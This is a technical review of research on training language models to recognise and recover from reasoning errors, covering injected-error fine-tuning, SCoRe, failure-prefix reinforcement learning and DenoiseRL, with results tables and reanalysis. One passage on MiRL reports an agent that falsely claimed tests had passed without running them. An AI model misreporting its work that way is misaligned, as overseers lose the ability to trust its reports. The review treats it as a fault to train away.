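But even the pretrained model used the reflection token in only 4.5% of its outputs, and only 12.7% of those reflections fixed an error. If each of those outputs contained one reflection, the model repaired an error in about 0.6% of outputs, far too few to explain an 8-point gain. Zhang, Wei and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to reduced overfitting, because the constantly changing errors kept the model from memorising its training sequences. In a small test, they inserted the token by hand after 10 errors the model had missed. The model corrected two, so recognising these errors would not have been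 enough to fix most of them.

### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Retry data usually contains isolated errors, but a model can also train on a whole search, including every dead end. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested this approach on Sudoku and CountDown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They trained one small model on the full record of a search program that tried a path, backed up when it failed and tried another. They trained a second model only on the correct paths. In the tests, the second model could make several independent attempts, and both models had the same amount of computation.

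The model trained on correct paths did better on CountDown, and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. On CountDown, the backtracking model copied the search program's behavior, including its inefficiencies. The program solved only 57% of the training problems, and larger models trained on its records did no better than small ones. On Sudoku, the program solved about 97% of the puzzles, so copying it helped more. The search also goes much deeper in Sudoku, which makes backtracking more useful.

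The CountDown result qualifies Ye and colleagues' finding that more mistakes are better. The errors in their training data were random, so the model had no particular wrong step to learn. A search program makes its mistakes in a regular order, which a model can predict and imitate. The comparison also favours independent attempts, because in both games a program can easily check which attempt succeeded. After later reinforcement learning, the CountDown model was no longer tied to the program's search patterns and solved nearly 70% of the test problems.

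### Correction text in general-purpose models

Ye and colleagues suspected that ordinary training text contains few corrections, because people delete their mistakes before publishing. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that backtracking and checking were indeed rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text.

Language models develop some ability to correct errors during ordinary pretraining. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI inserted errors into written reasoning and tested whether models could still reach the right answer. The paper reports that this ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily. A model with 7 billion parameters showed it on all six tasks after training on 4 trillion tokens. For a general model, the question is therefore whether extra correction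 text adds to what it already learns.

*Cognitive Behaviors* tested this with Llama-3.2-3B. One copy continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Another copy received the same amount of text with few of these habits. A larger model had rewritten both sets into the same format, so the format could not explain a difference in results. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on CountDown. The first caught up with Qwen-2.5-3B, a model that already had these habits, while the second improved only a little.

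This is good evidence that a small amount of such text can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It does not separate the effects of backtracking and checking from those of the other two habits. In a related experiment, a short round of fine-tuning on reasoning that showed the habits prepared the model equally well when all the solutions were wrong.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports using similar text to train a full-scale open model. The developers added it during midtraining, a stage after the main pretraining that uses less text, chosen more carefully. Two OpenAI models generated reasoning for tasks that included debugging programs, evaluating work and backtracking. In small trial runs, this material raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics test and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests, compared with a strong mix of mathematics and code.

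The gains came with some loss of other abilities. In another trial, the developers combined this text with puzzles whose answers a program can check, and compared the mix with ordinary web text. The score on one mathematics test rose from 6.3 to 13.6, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55.2 to 53.7. In larger runs, a mix with many kinds of written reasoning and instructions did better on every group of tests than one without them.

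These trials don't isolate the effect of corrections. In some of the tasks labelled as backtracking, the model works back from an answer to the original problem, which involves no mistake. The scores measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the model made fewer errors or repaired more of them.

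## Fine-tuning on injected errors

Many developers would benefit if fine-tuning could teach a finished model to correct itself, because it costs far less than pretraining. Wu and colleagues tested this by adapting Goff and colleagues' driving method to written reasoning. They injected masked errors and trained the model to follow them with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The best of the resulting models corrected nearly all injected errors but fewer than half of the errors that arose naturally.

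### How the experiment worked

Wu and colleagues used three small models, Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). The two tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They used only Sudoku puzzles solvable by repeatedly filling a cell that has only one possible number left.

For each task, two copies of each model were fine-tuned. One copy trained only on correct solutions. The other trained on a mix of 80% correct solutions and 20% solutions with one to four errors injected at random steps.

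To make the injected errors realistic, they first studied the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions. They settled on six types for multiplication:

| Error type | What the program does | Share of errors in additions | Share of errors in other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry error | Adds or omits a carry where a column sums to 9 or 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Small offset | Adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
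| Large offset | Adds a random whole number from −100 to 100 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Wrong digit | Replaces one digit with any other | 12.5% | 25% |
| Nearby digit | Replaces one digit with another at most 2 away | 12.5% | 25% |
| Two wrong digits | Replaces two neighbouring digits at random | 20% | 40% |

They tuned these shares to maximise the accuracy of a fourth model, Gemma 2, which they left out of the main comparison. In Sudoku, half of the injected errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number. Training on invalid moves alone did not teach the model to correct errors.

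In multiplication, training on injected errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points at best. After training on correct solutions, Qwen already scored 92%, which left little room to improve, but Llama scored only 2%. In Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and did not improve for Gemma.

### Injected errors and natural errors

The gains might have been small because the injected errors were unrealistic, so Wu and colleagues checked how well their program reproduced the models' real mistakes in multiplication. They took 100 flawed solutions from the copy trained on correct solutions, cut each off just before its first error, and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. These included the exact mistake for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's.

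Even a rare error is likely to appear at least once in 10,000 tries, but the program produced many of the real mistakes often. For about 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's, it had a more than 15% chance of producing the exact mistake on a single try.

To measure recovery directly, they then cut off a solution immediately after its first error and let the model trained on injected errors continue. They counted the error as recognized if the next line was the exclamation, and as corrected if the line after that was right. The errors came either from the program or from the copy trained on correct solutions.

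| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues call the natural errors "on-policy", but another copy of the model made them. The two copies started from the same model and probably have similar weaknesses, but the copy trained on injected errors might have got some of these steps right. The test may therefore overstate how often that copy would correct its own errors, which occur only on steps it gets wrong.

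Making the model's output more random did not generally help it correct errors in multiplication. Giving the exclamation and the correction up to twice the usual weight in training made no clear difference either.

Qwen often recognised a natural error but failed to fix it. In multiplication, it repeated the same wrong step in 25% of its failed corrections. Out of 100 natural errors, it recognised 78 and corrected 40, leaving 38 recognised but uncorrected. A quarter of the 60 failures is 15, so it repeated the error in at most about 40% of those 38 cases. Wu and colleagues write elsewhere that models almost always repeat the error in this situation, so the true rate is unclear.

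### Why a second attempt tends to repeat the error

Wu and colleagues conclude that the injected errors did not match the model's own, even though the program that injected them could produce nearly all of the same wrong numbers. The likely difference is where the errors occur. The program chooses steps at random, and the model can do most of those steps, so correcting an injected error usually takes only a computation the model can already do. The model's own errors occur at steps where its computation failed, and correcting them usually means doing the same computation again.

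A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 95% of steps are easy, and the model gets 99% of them right. The other 5% are hard, and it gets 20% of them right. Suppose also that it recognises every error and that a retry has the same chance of success as a first attempt. Over 10,000 steps, this gives:

| | Easy steps | Hard steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
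| The model's own errors | 95 | 400 | 495 |
| Own errors fixed by a retry | 94 | 80 | 174 (35%) |
| Share of injected errors fixed by a retry | 99% | 20% | 95% |

The same model fixes 95% of injected errors and 35% of its own. If its retries on hard steps always produced the same wrong answer, it would fix only 19% of its own errors.

More generally, let p be the model's chance of getting a step right, which varies from step to step. A retry fixes a share E[p] of randomly placed errors, where E is the average over all steps. For the model's own errors, the share is

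E[p] − Var(p) / (1 − E[p]).

The gap grows with the variance of p, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across the steps. To close it, the program would have to put more errors on the steps that are hard for the model, rather than make the wrong digits more realistic. The model would still need a better way to do those steps.

A model can fail to recognise an error because it repeats the error when checking. If it checks a sum by working it out again and gets the same wrong result, it finds nothing to correct. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku partly because checking a move is much easier than finding one, but Qwen still recognised only 8% of natural errors, possibly because it misread the board the same way both times.

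The driving method avoids this problem because the policy chooses a steering angle for the car's new position, and the error that caused the drift does not make that choice harder. A language model retrying a sum, however, has to solve the same sum it just got wrong.

Wu and colleagues did not measure how hard each step was for their models, so this explanation is an inference. A separate experiment supports part of it. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) cut off solutions by three Qwen3 models just after a verified error and had the models continue in their reasoning mode. The models recovered in 48.5–66% of attempts. Also giving them a correct worked solution raised the rate to 74.5–88.5%. A solution to a different problem lowered the rate, so the improvement came from information that did not depend on the failed computation, rather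 than from the extra text alone.

When asked directly, the models judged only 13% to 25.5% of flawed prefixes to be wrong, even with the worked solution. A model can evidently reach a correct answer after an error without being able to identify the error. Such a recovery would not count in Wu and colleagues' test, which required the exclamation to come first.

### Correcting a whole answer

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported similar problems in larger models. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its first answer might contain an error, but not whether it did. Without training in self-correction, the model did worse on the second attempt because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong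 to right.

"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" tested two kinds of supervised training. STaR trained the model on its own successful revisions. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a separate correct answer to the same problem and trained the model to produce the correct answer after the wrong one. Both used answers generated by the original model, so the errors were ones it had actually made.

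Pair-SFT is based on *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, in which Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a separate corrector on another model's outputs. They favoured training pairs whose better answer closely resembled the worse one. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, the corrector raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 8.6% to 21.3%. A model can therefore learn to correct errors from supervised examples, at least when a different model makes the errors, though the corrector may have solved some problems from scratch instead of correcting the earlier answer.

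Kumar and colleagues used a single model for both attempts. The table includes their reinforcement learning method, SCoRe, for comparison.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
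| Pair-SFT, with pairs of correct answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

One cause of the poor supervised results was covariate shift. During training, Pair-SFT became better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own new answers. Similarly, in a programming test, Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

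The other cause was what Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse, in which the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. Adding pairs of correct answers was meant to keep Pair-SFT from making correct answers wrong, but it stopped the model from correcting any errors.

Reinforcement learning addresses covariate shift because the model practises on its own first attempts. But ordinary reinforcement learning also collapsed, since repeating a good first answer can earn as much reward on the training problems as correcting a bad one. SCoRe discourages this in two stages:

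1. Reward correct second attempts, and penalise the model if its first attempts move away from those of the original model.
2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) for the second.

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The bonus is therefore α when the model corrects a wrong answer and −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. SCoRe gained 4.4 points between attempts, compared with 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

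The paper's headline improvement in self-correction, 15.6 points, is the difference between the model's loss of 11.2 points before SCoRe training and its gain of 4.4 afterward. Of this improvement, 14.4 points come from changing fewer correct answers to incorrect ones and only 1.2 from fixing more incorrect answers. SCoRe had fewer incorrect first attempts to fix, but it fixed only 14.5% of them.

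The programming results are better evidence of repair. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model trained with SCoRe changed 15.2% of all answers from wrong to right, up from 7.9% before that training.

### Training on the model's own failures

Supervised training can also use the model's own errors if good corrections are available. In *Reflective Recovery*, a model attempts 3,000 difficult mathematics problems eight times each. A program cuts each failed attempt in half, the model writes five new endings for the first half, and the program keeps those that reach the right answer. The model then trains on the new endings, with the first half masked.

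The main comparison was with training on the same number of complete correct solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, before training, 34.7% after training on correct solutions and 37.5% after training on recoveries. Across seven tests, training on recoveries gave an average score about 1.4 points higher than training on correct solutions, both for this model and for a 14-billion-parameter one.

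It is uncertain how much of this advantage comes from recovery. A failed attempt may go wrong only in its second half, in which case the prefix contains no error. The direct evidence is a count of phrases in the models' answers. On 2024 AIME problems, the model trained on recoveries wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the other model. The count does not show how often the model was wrong, or whether it then fixed the error.

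Keeping only successful endings also favours errors that the model can already overcome. A second round of data collection partly addressed this by resampling from failed recovery attempts. With 10,000 training examples, including data from the second round raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 33.3% to 43.3%. Without that data, the score fell from 40.0% to 33.3% as the training set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples. The paper reports a similar decline for training on correct solutions and presents recovery training as the remedy, but this seems to depend on the harder examples from the second round.

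Qiu and Agarwal checked that their prefixes contained errors, and their result was less encouraging. A copy of Qwen3 that could see the worked solution wrote corrections to the model's own mistakes. Training on these corrections made the model better at predicting unseen corrections, but it recovered from errors less often than a model trained without them. The comparison model learned from the copy's choices at each token. When corrections replaced this training entirely, average accuracy on five mathematics competitions fell below the untrained level by 7.25 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.42 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. This was a small pilot with 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the untrained models already scored 86% to 92% on them.

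The quality of the corrective label matters as well as the source of the error. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) studied on-policy distillation on problems that the student model could not yet solve. The student's choices moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on new problems fell. The paper attributes this to the teacher having to continue from the student's wrong step, which means its guidance may reinforce the flawed solution instead of correcting it.

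### Leaving the correction to a search

Another way to avoid repeating an error is to remove it and try something else. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained Llama models on CountDown, the number game. Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions. Each of the others contained a partial solution and an injected error, and ended with a special token that called for backtracking. These examples therefore taught the models to recognize an error but not to correct it. A loss mask excluded the error itself, so the models were not trained to produce it.

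When the 1-billion-parameter model wrote a single answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, it solved 28.9% of the problems, compared with 28.6% for a model trained only on correct solutions. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse with the error data, solving 27.6% compared with 34.0% when trained only on correct solutions.

The smaller model's accuracy rose sharply, to 70.7% of the problems, when a program generated 32 continuations and chose the one in which the model was most confident. Letting the program go back one step and try again after a backtracking token raised this to 73.5%. Backtracking therefore added about 3 points, and most of the gain came from generating many continuations and choosing among them.

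Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on correct answers that the search had found. The first round raised its accuracy by about 40 points when it gave a single answer. Because this round trained the model on successful solutions, the gain does not show that it had learned to recover from errors while writing one.

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) collected errors from the model they were training. The model explores partial solutions, and an exact checker identifies the branches that fail. For each failed branch, the model learns to name the earlier step it should return to. A program then removes the abandoned branch from the prefix and can leave a short note about what went wrong. Without the note, the model may repeat the mistake because the prefix contains no record of what it has already tried. Adding notes raised accuracy on Sudoku.

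Their clearest success came on a maze-like task in which the model could see only the exits from its current position. With 300 training examples, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 76.5% of the mazes, compared with 3.8% after training on correct paths alone. The task avoids both difficulties that Wu and colleagues found, because the model can see when it has reached a dead end, without having to discover the error by reasoning, and can correct the error by choosing another exit.

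In 4×4 Sudoku, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 65% of a mixed set of puzzles after training on correct solutions and 82% after several rounds of exploration and training. Beresnev and colleagues also trained a fresh copy once on all the data from those rounds, and it solved only 69%. This suggests that errors are more useful to the model that made them, although the two methods also organised the training differently.

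Backtracking accounts for only part of the gains. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, success rose from 29.4% to 50.4%, although the paper's abstract gives a gain of only 13 points. The recovery-trained model solved nearly 700 tasks that the comparison model did not, and backtracking helped with just over 11% of them. Training may have improved the model's first choices on the other tasks. In Sudoku, more training on failed branches made the model better at choosing where to return but usually reduced the share of puzzles it solved.

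### Why retry data worked in pretraining

Injected errors produced large gains in the pretraining experiments by Ye and colleagues. The training stage alone does not explain the gains, because training all the weights for a long time after pretraining also worked. Even LoRA occasionally beat the original model when it used a very high rank, a loss mask and a retry rate of 0.5.

Ye and colleagues trained on at least 39 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues report 10,000 training steps with four solutions each and a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution, which comes to at most about 41 million tokens.

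Errors were also less frequent in Wu and colleagues' data. Their solutions contained 0.5 injected errors on average, or about 0.07 per step in a seven-step multiplication, which corresponds to a retry rate of just under 0.07. At a rate of 0.05, Ye and colleagues' models gained between 0.5 and 6.2 points on the longest problems, close to the small gains in multiplication, and their large gains came at higher rates.

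The kind of error matters too. In the synthetic word problems, a model that started on a quantity too early could correct this by switching to another, and often several would do. A wrong sum, by contrast, has only one correction, and the model has to redo the same addition to find it. Sudoku also often allows several good moves, which may be why injected errors helped more there than in multiplication.

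No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Ye and colleagues measured how often the final solution was right, while Wu and colleagues also measured whether a model could continue correctly from an error already in the text. Running the latter test on a model pretrained on retry data would show how much of its higher accuracy comes from recovery.

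## Reinforcement learning from wrong beginnings

Supervised training on mistakes needs a corrective label for each one, and a model may learn to produce such labels without being able to work out a correction for itself. Reinforcement learning needs no label. Someone supplies the mistake, and the model has to find its own way to the right answer:

1. Take a problem whose final answer a program can check.
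2. Place the first part of a wrong solution at the start of the model's response.
3. Let the model continue from there several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
4. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. Make the continuations with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Leave the prefix out of the update.

For example, *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a school with between 150 and 200 students. If one student is absent, the rest divide equally into six sections, and the task is to find the sum of all possible enrolments. In the prefix, a weaker model treats 103 as a number between 150 and 200, overlooks most of the valid numbers, and ends with 193 + 199 = 392. The model in training continues with "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", finds all nine valid numbers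 and reaches the correct sum, 1,575.

SCoRe, the method from the previous section, also used reinforcement learning, but it had the model write a complete second answer. Here the mistake is in an answer the model is still writing.

### Why solved problems stop teaching

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, attempt i receives the advantage

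Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. Leaving out some safeguards against large updates, the loss for a group of N attempts is

L = −(1/N) Σ Aᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, z),

where q is the problem, z is the prefix and yᵢ is the continuation. A positive advantage makes a continuation more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The loss has no term for the probability of the prefix itself, which has the same effect as a loss mask.

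With 16 attempts, the advantages are:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Sum of all advantages, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 16 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

When all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model has a 99% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, this happens 85% of the time. If a misleading prefix lowers the chance to 50%, a typical group has about eight right and eight wrong answers, and the chance that all 16 rewards are the same falls to about 1 in 33,000.

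### Practising on rare failures

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to "saturated" problems, which a model almost always solves. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model already got 82.6% of its answers right on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. When it attempted each problem 128 times, it never failed on 2,455 of them and failed one to seven times on another 2,147.

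For each of the 2,147 problems, Kim and colleagues took one of those rare wrong solutions, cut it off at 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue each prefix 32 times. They kept the prefix whose success rate was closest to 50%. They then trained with a variant of GRPO, in which a group of identical rewards also provides no learning signal.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

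| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.6% |
| All of MATH, no prefixes | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 saturated problems, no prefixes | 40.7% |
| The same problems, with prefixes chosen for a 50% success rate | 44.5% |
| The same problems, with the first half of each wrong solution | 44.3% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty, no prefixes | 44.0% |

The prefixes made problems that had stopped being useful about as valuable as new, harder ones. The exact difficulty mattered little, since aiming for a success rate of 25% or 75% still gave averages of 44.2% and 43.9%, respectively. Adding problems the model had not yet mastered, without prefixes, reduced the average to 42.3%.

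Kim and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They chose 131 problems from the MATH500 test set that each of five models had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model then had to continue from the opening of one of its own wrong answers and, separately, from the opening of one of its own correct answers. With openings that covered 30% of the original answer, accuracy was:

| Training | No opening | Opening of a wrong answer | Opening of a correct answer |
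|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Saturated problems, no prefixes | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Prefixes chosen for a 50% success rate | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| First half of each wrong solution | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

The most informative comparison is with the model trained on medium-difficulty problems. It was about as accurate as the two trained on wrong beginnings when it started from scratch, but it lost 16.9 points after a wrong opening, while those two lost 6.5 and 3.3. General improvement therefore doesn't explain their resistance to errors. The test also uses each model's own errors, which Wu and colleagues' models often failed to correct. One weakness is that the five models started from different wrong answers. If training made early mistakes rarer, the first 30% of a failed answer would be less likely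 to contain the mistake.

The last column shows that both models trained on wrong beginnings also gained about 8 points less from a correct opening than the original model did. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but at this length it is similar in size to the reduction in losses from wrong openings. A model that had learned to tell good reasoning from bad would resist wrong openings and still make full use of correct ones. These models seem partly to have learned to rely less on whatever is already written.

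### Borrowing a weaker model's errors

A designer can also collect wrong solutions from another model. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to produce wrong answers to the MATH training problems, then trained two stronger models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, to continue from those answers.

They define the noise intensity of a prefix z on a problem q as the accuracy it costs the model:

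Intensity(z; q) = (accuracy from the problem alone) − (accuracy when continuing from z).

If the model solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch and 65% of the time after the prefix, the intensity is 0.15. Under this definition, a prefix can count as noise without containing a false statement. It may commit the solution to an unproductive approach, such as testing possible roots of an equation one by one when the problem asks only for their sum.

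The same prefix becomes less of an obstacle as the model improves. Xu and colleagues therefore gave every problem its own controller, which adjusts the fraction ρ of the wrong solution that the model sees. After each group of 16 attempts with success rate a, the controller sets

ρ_new = ρ + 0.2 × (a − 0.75),

and keeps the result between 0 and 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the next prefix is longer by 5% of the wrong solution. If 12 succeed, the length stays the same, and if only 8 succeed, it shrinks by 5%. A program rounds the cut to the end of a line. Once a problem's fraction has settled, a new problem takes its place and starts at the current average fraction.

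The table gives the average over four mathematics tests and BBEH, a set of difficult general reasoning tasks.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 29.3% |
| GRPO without prefixes | 39.6% | 43.0% |
| GRPO with correct prefixes from the weaker model | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| GRPO with wrong prefixes (DenoiseRL) | 42.2% | 44.9% |

Wrong prefixes added 2.6 and 1.9 points to ordinary GRPO, and 2.5 and 2.4 points to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO.

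Training with correct prefixes gave worse results than training with no prefixes. Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of wrong prefixes comes from learning to recover, not from continuing someone else's text. But another possible explanation is that correct prefixes make problems easier, which further weakens the learning signal from problems the model already solves most of the time.

That explanation predicts that correct prefixes will help on problems the model almost never solves, where it learns nothing from a group of 16 failures either. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) supports this. It trains models on hard problems with prefixes from successful solutions, and reports that the improvement can carry over to the same problems without the prefixes. In one set of experiments, the prefix was a different problem, which helped when the two problems were sufficiently related but otherwise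 did no better than training without a prefix. Whether a prefix should be right or wrong may therefore depend on how hard the problem is for the model.

### Injecting a single error

Both methods so far use whole stretches of failed reasoning, in which the mistake may be anywhere or absent. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) controlled the error more closely by having GPT-4o-mini write a single opening step containing exactly one mistake. The mistake was either a calculation error, such as a flipped sign or a dropped term, or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule or an unjustified conclusion.

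Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on 500 problems, some with flawed openings and some without, and tested on 100 others. The same generator produced the flawed openings for both training and testing.

| Training | Accuracy without an opening | Accuracy after a flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| GRPO, no flawed openings | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
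| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Ordinary training improved the model by 10 points on clean problems but did not improve its recovery from errors. Training on both kinds of error kept that improvement and added 5 points when the solution began with an error. Amjith and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from reasoning errors because it has to judge whether a step is valid, not just repeat a calculation.

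However, the 5-point advantage could be chance, because it amounts to five problems out of 100 and each score in the right-hand column has a standard error of about 4 points. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap too much for strong conclusions. The training was also short, at 150 steps, with only two attempts per problem. If the model has a 20% chance of succeeding after a flawed opening, both attempts fail 64% of the time, and it learns nothing from those pairs.

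### Whose errors to use

In supervised fine-tuning, the source of the errors seemed decisive, because models corrected errors like those in their training data much better than other errors. But when Xu and colleagues compared sources of prefixes for the 4-billion-parameter model, the model's own errors were not the best choice:

| Source of the prefixes | Average accuracy | Average noise intensity | Noise intensity late in training |
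|---|---|---|---|
| No prefixes | 39.6% | – | – |
| Random tokens | 40.5% | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| The model's own errors from before training | 40.7% | 14.9 points | 2.2 points |
| A weaker model's errors | 42.2% | 6.9 points | 3.9 points |

Xu and colleagues measured the intensities in a separate run with prefixes of fixed length. The model's own errors were the most misleading at first but lost most of their effect during training. The weaker model's errors remained an obstacle longer. Differences of about a point may be due to chance, since two of the five tests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, have only 30 problems each.

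The comparison covers only old errors, collected once before training. Several results suggest that training on a model's current errors might work better. When Kim and colleagues' model stopped improving, more training on the same prefixes did not help, but training on a new set of failures from the improved model raised its average from 44.5% to 45.0%. In safety training, *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continually collected new unsafe reasoning from the model and mostly outperformed RECAP, which uses fixed unsafe prefixes.

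*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for models that call external software. When a call fails during training, the method adds an error message and has the model try again several times from that point, using the most recent failures first. Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use rose from 42.75% to 46.75%, and its error recovery rate rose by 5.7 points. Because the error message reveals the failure, this setting mainly trains correction, not recognition. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also builds correction exercises from a model's own failed attempts, and reports better reasoning and correction across 11 mathematics and programming tests.

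Errors that the model didn't make itself may also do less harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. In supervised training, both the error and its correction come from outside, and the model learns to copy a correction that may not suit its own mistakes. Under GRPO, only the starting point comes from outside. The model writes the continuation, makes new errors along the way, and earns a reward only if it overcomes them.

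The two lines of research also measured different things. Wu and colleagues checked whether a model could correct a particular error, while Xu and colleagues compared scores on ordinary tests and illustrated recovery with three examples. Training on a weaker model's errors could raise those scores without making the trained model better at correcting its own errors.

### Recovery skill or harder practice

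Wrong beginnings make problems harder, and training on harder problems can improve a model whether or not it learns to recover from errors. Random tokens also help, even though they contain no reasoning to correct, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from the added difficulty.

The controller in DenoiseRL provides stronger evidence. With a fixed 20% of each wrong solution as the prefix, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.5 points over its untrained score, barely more than the 13.0 points from GRPO without prefixes. The gain rose to 13.9 points when a controller set one prefix length for all problems, and to 15.6 when it set the length separately for each problem. Most of the advantage over ordinary GRPO therefore depended on keeping each problem at a suitable difficulty. Kim and colleagues could use a fixed cut without losing much, probably because they had already selected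 problems that were too easy.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, that unfamiliar text makes the model explore. They gave Qwen2.5-7B openings from weaker models on a fifth of its training problems, without selecting for wrong answers. Ordinary GRPO tends to narrow the range of solutions a model tries. It raised accuracy on a single attempt from 27.8% to 38.3%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts from 72.2% to 67.8%. Training with openings from Gemma-2-2B gave 39.0% on a single attempt and 70.7% over 128 attempts.

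Openings from Qwen models were higher quality but gave smaller gains overall, which Shen and colleagues attribute to how closely they resembled the model's own writing. Most openings from the weaker models were unhelpful or misleading, so accuracy can't explain the benefit. But the benefit depends on how many training problems have openings. When half of them did, the model solved 67.9% of problems within 128 attempts, almost the same as without any openings.

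Practice at difficult points can also teach a model to avoid mistakes rather than recover from them. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that works by typing commands into a computer. The model's attempts started just before the points where it had made common mistakes, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. It earned a reward only if it completed the task and avoided the mistake. On new examples, it made these mistakes 43% to 57% less often. Starting attempts just before the mistakes added 7.9 points to its score on one set of tasks.

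Models can learn to recover better without training on wrong beginnings. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted models with reasoning about a different problem and measured how often they still solved the original one. Ordinary GRPO raised this rate by between 15.3 and 28.9 points in two small models. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised recovery from a single wrong digit from 7.8% to between 40.1% and 46.1%, counting only continuations that did not announce a correction.

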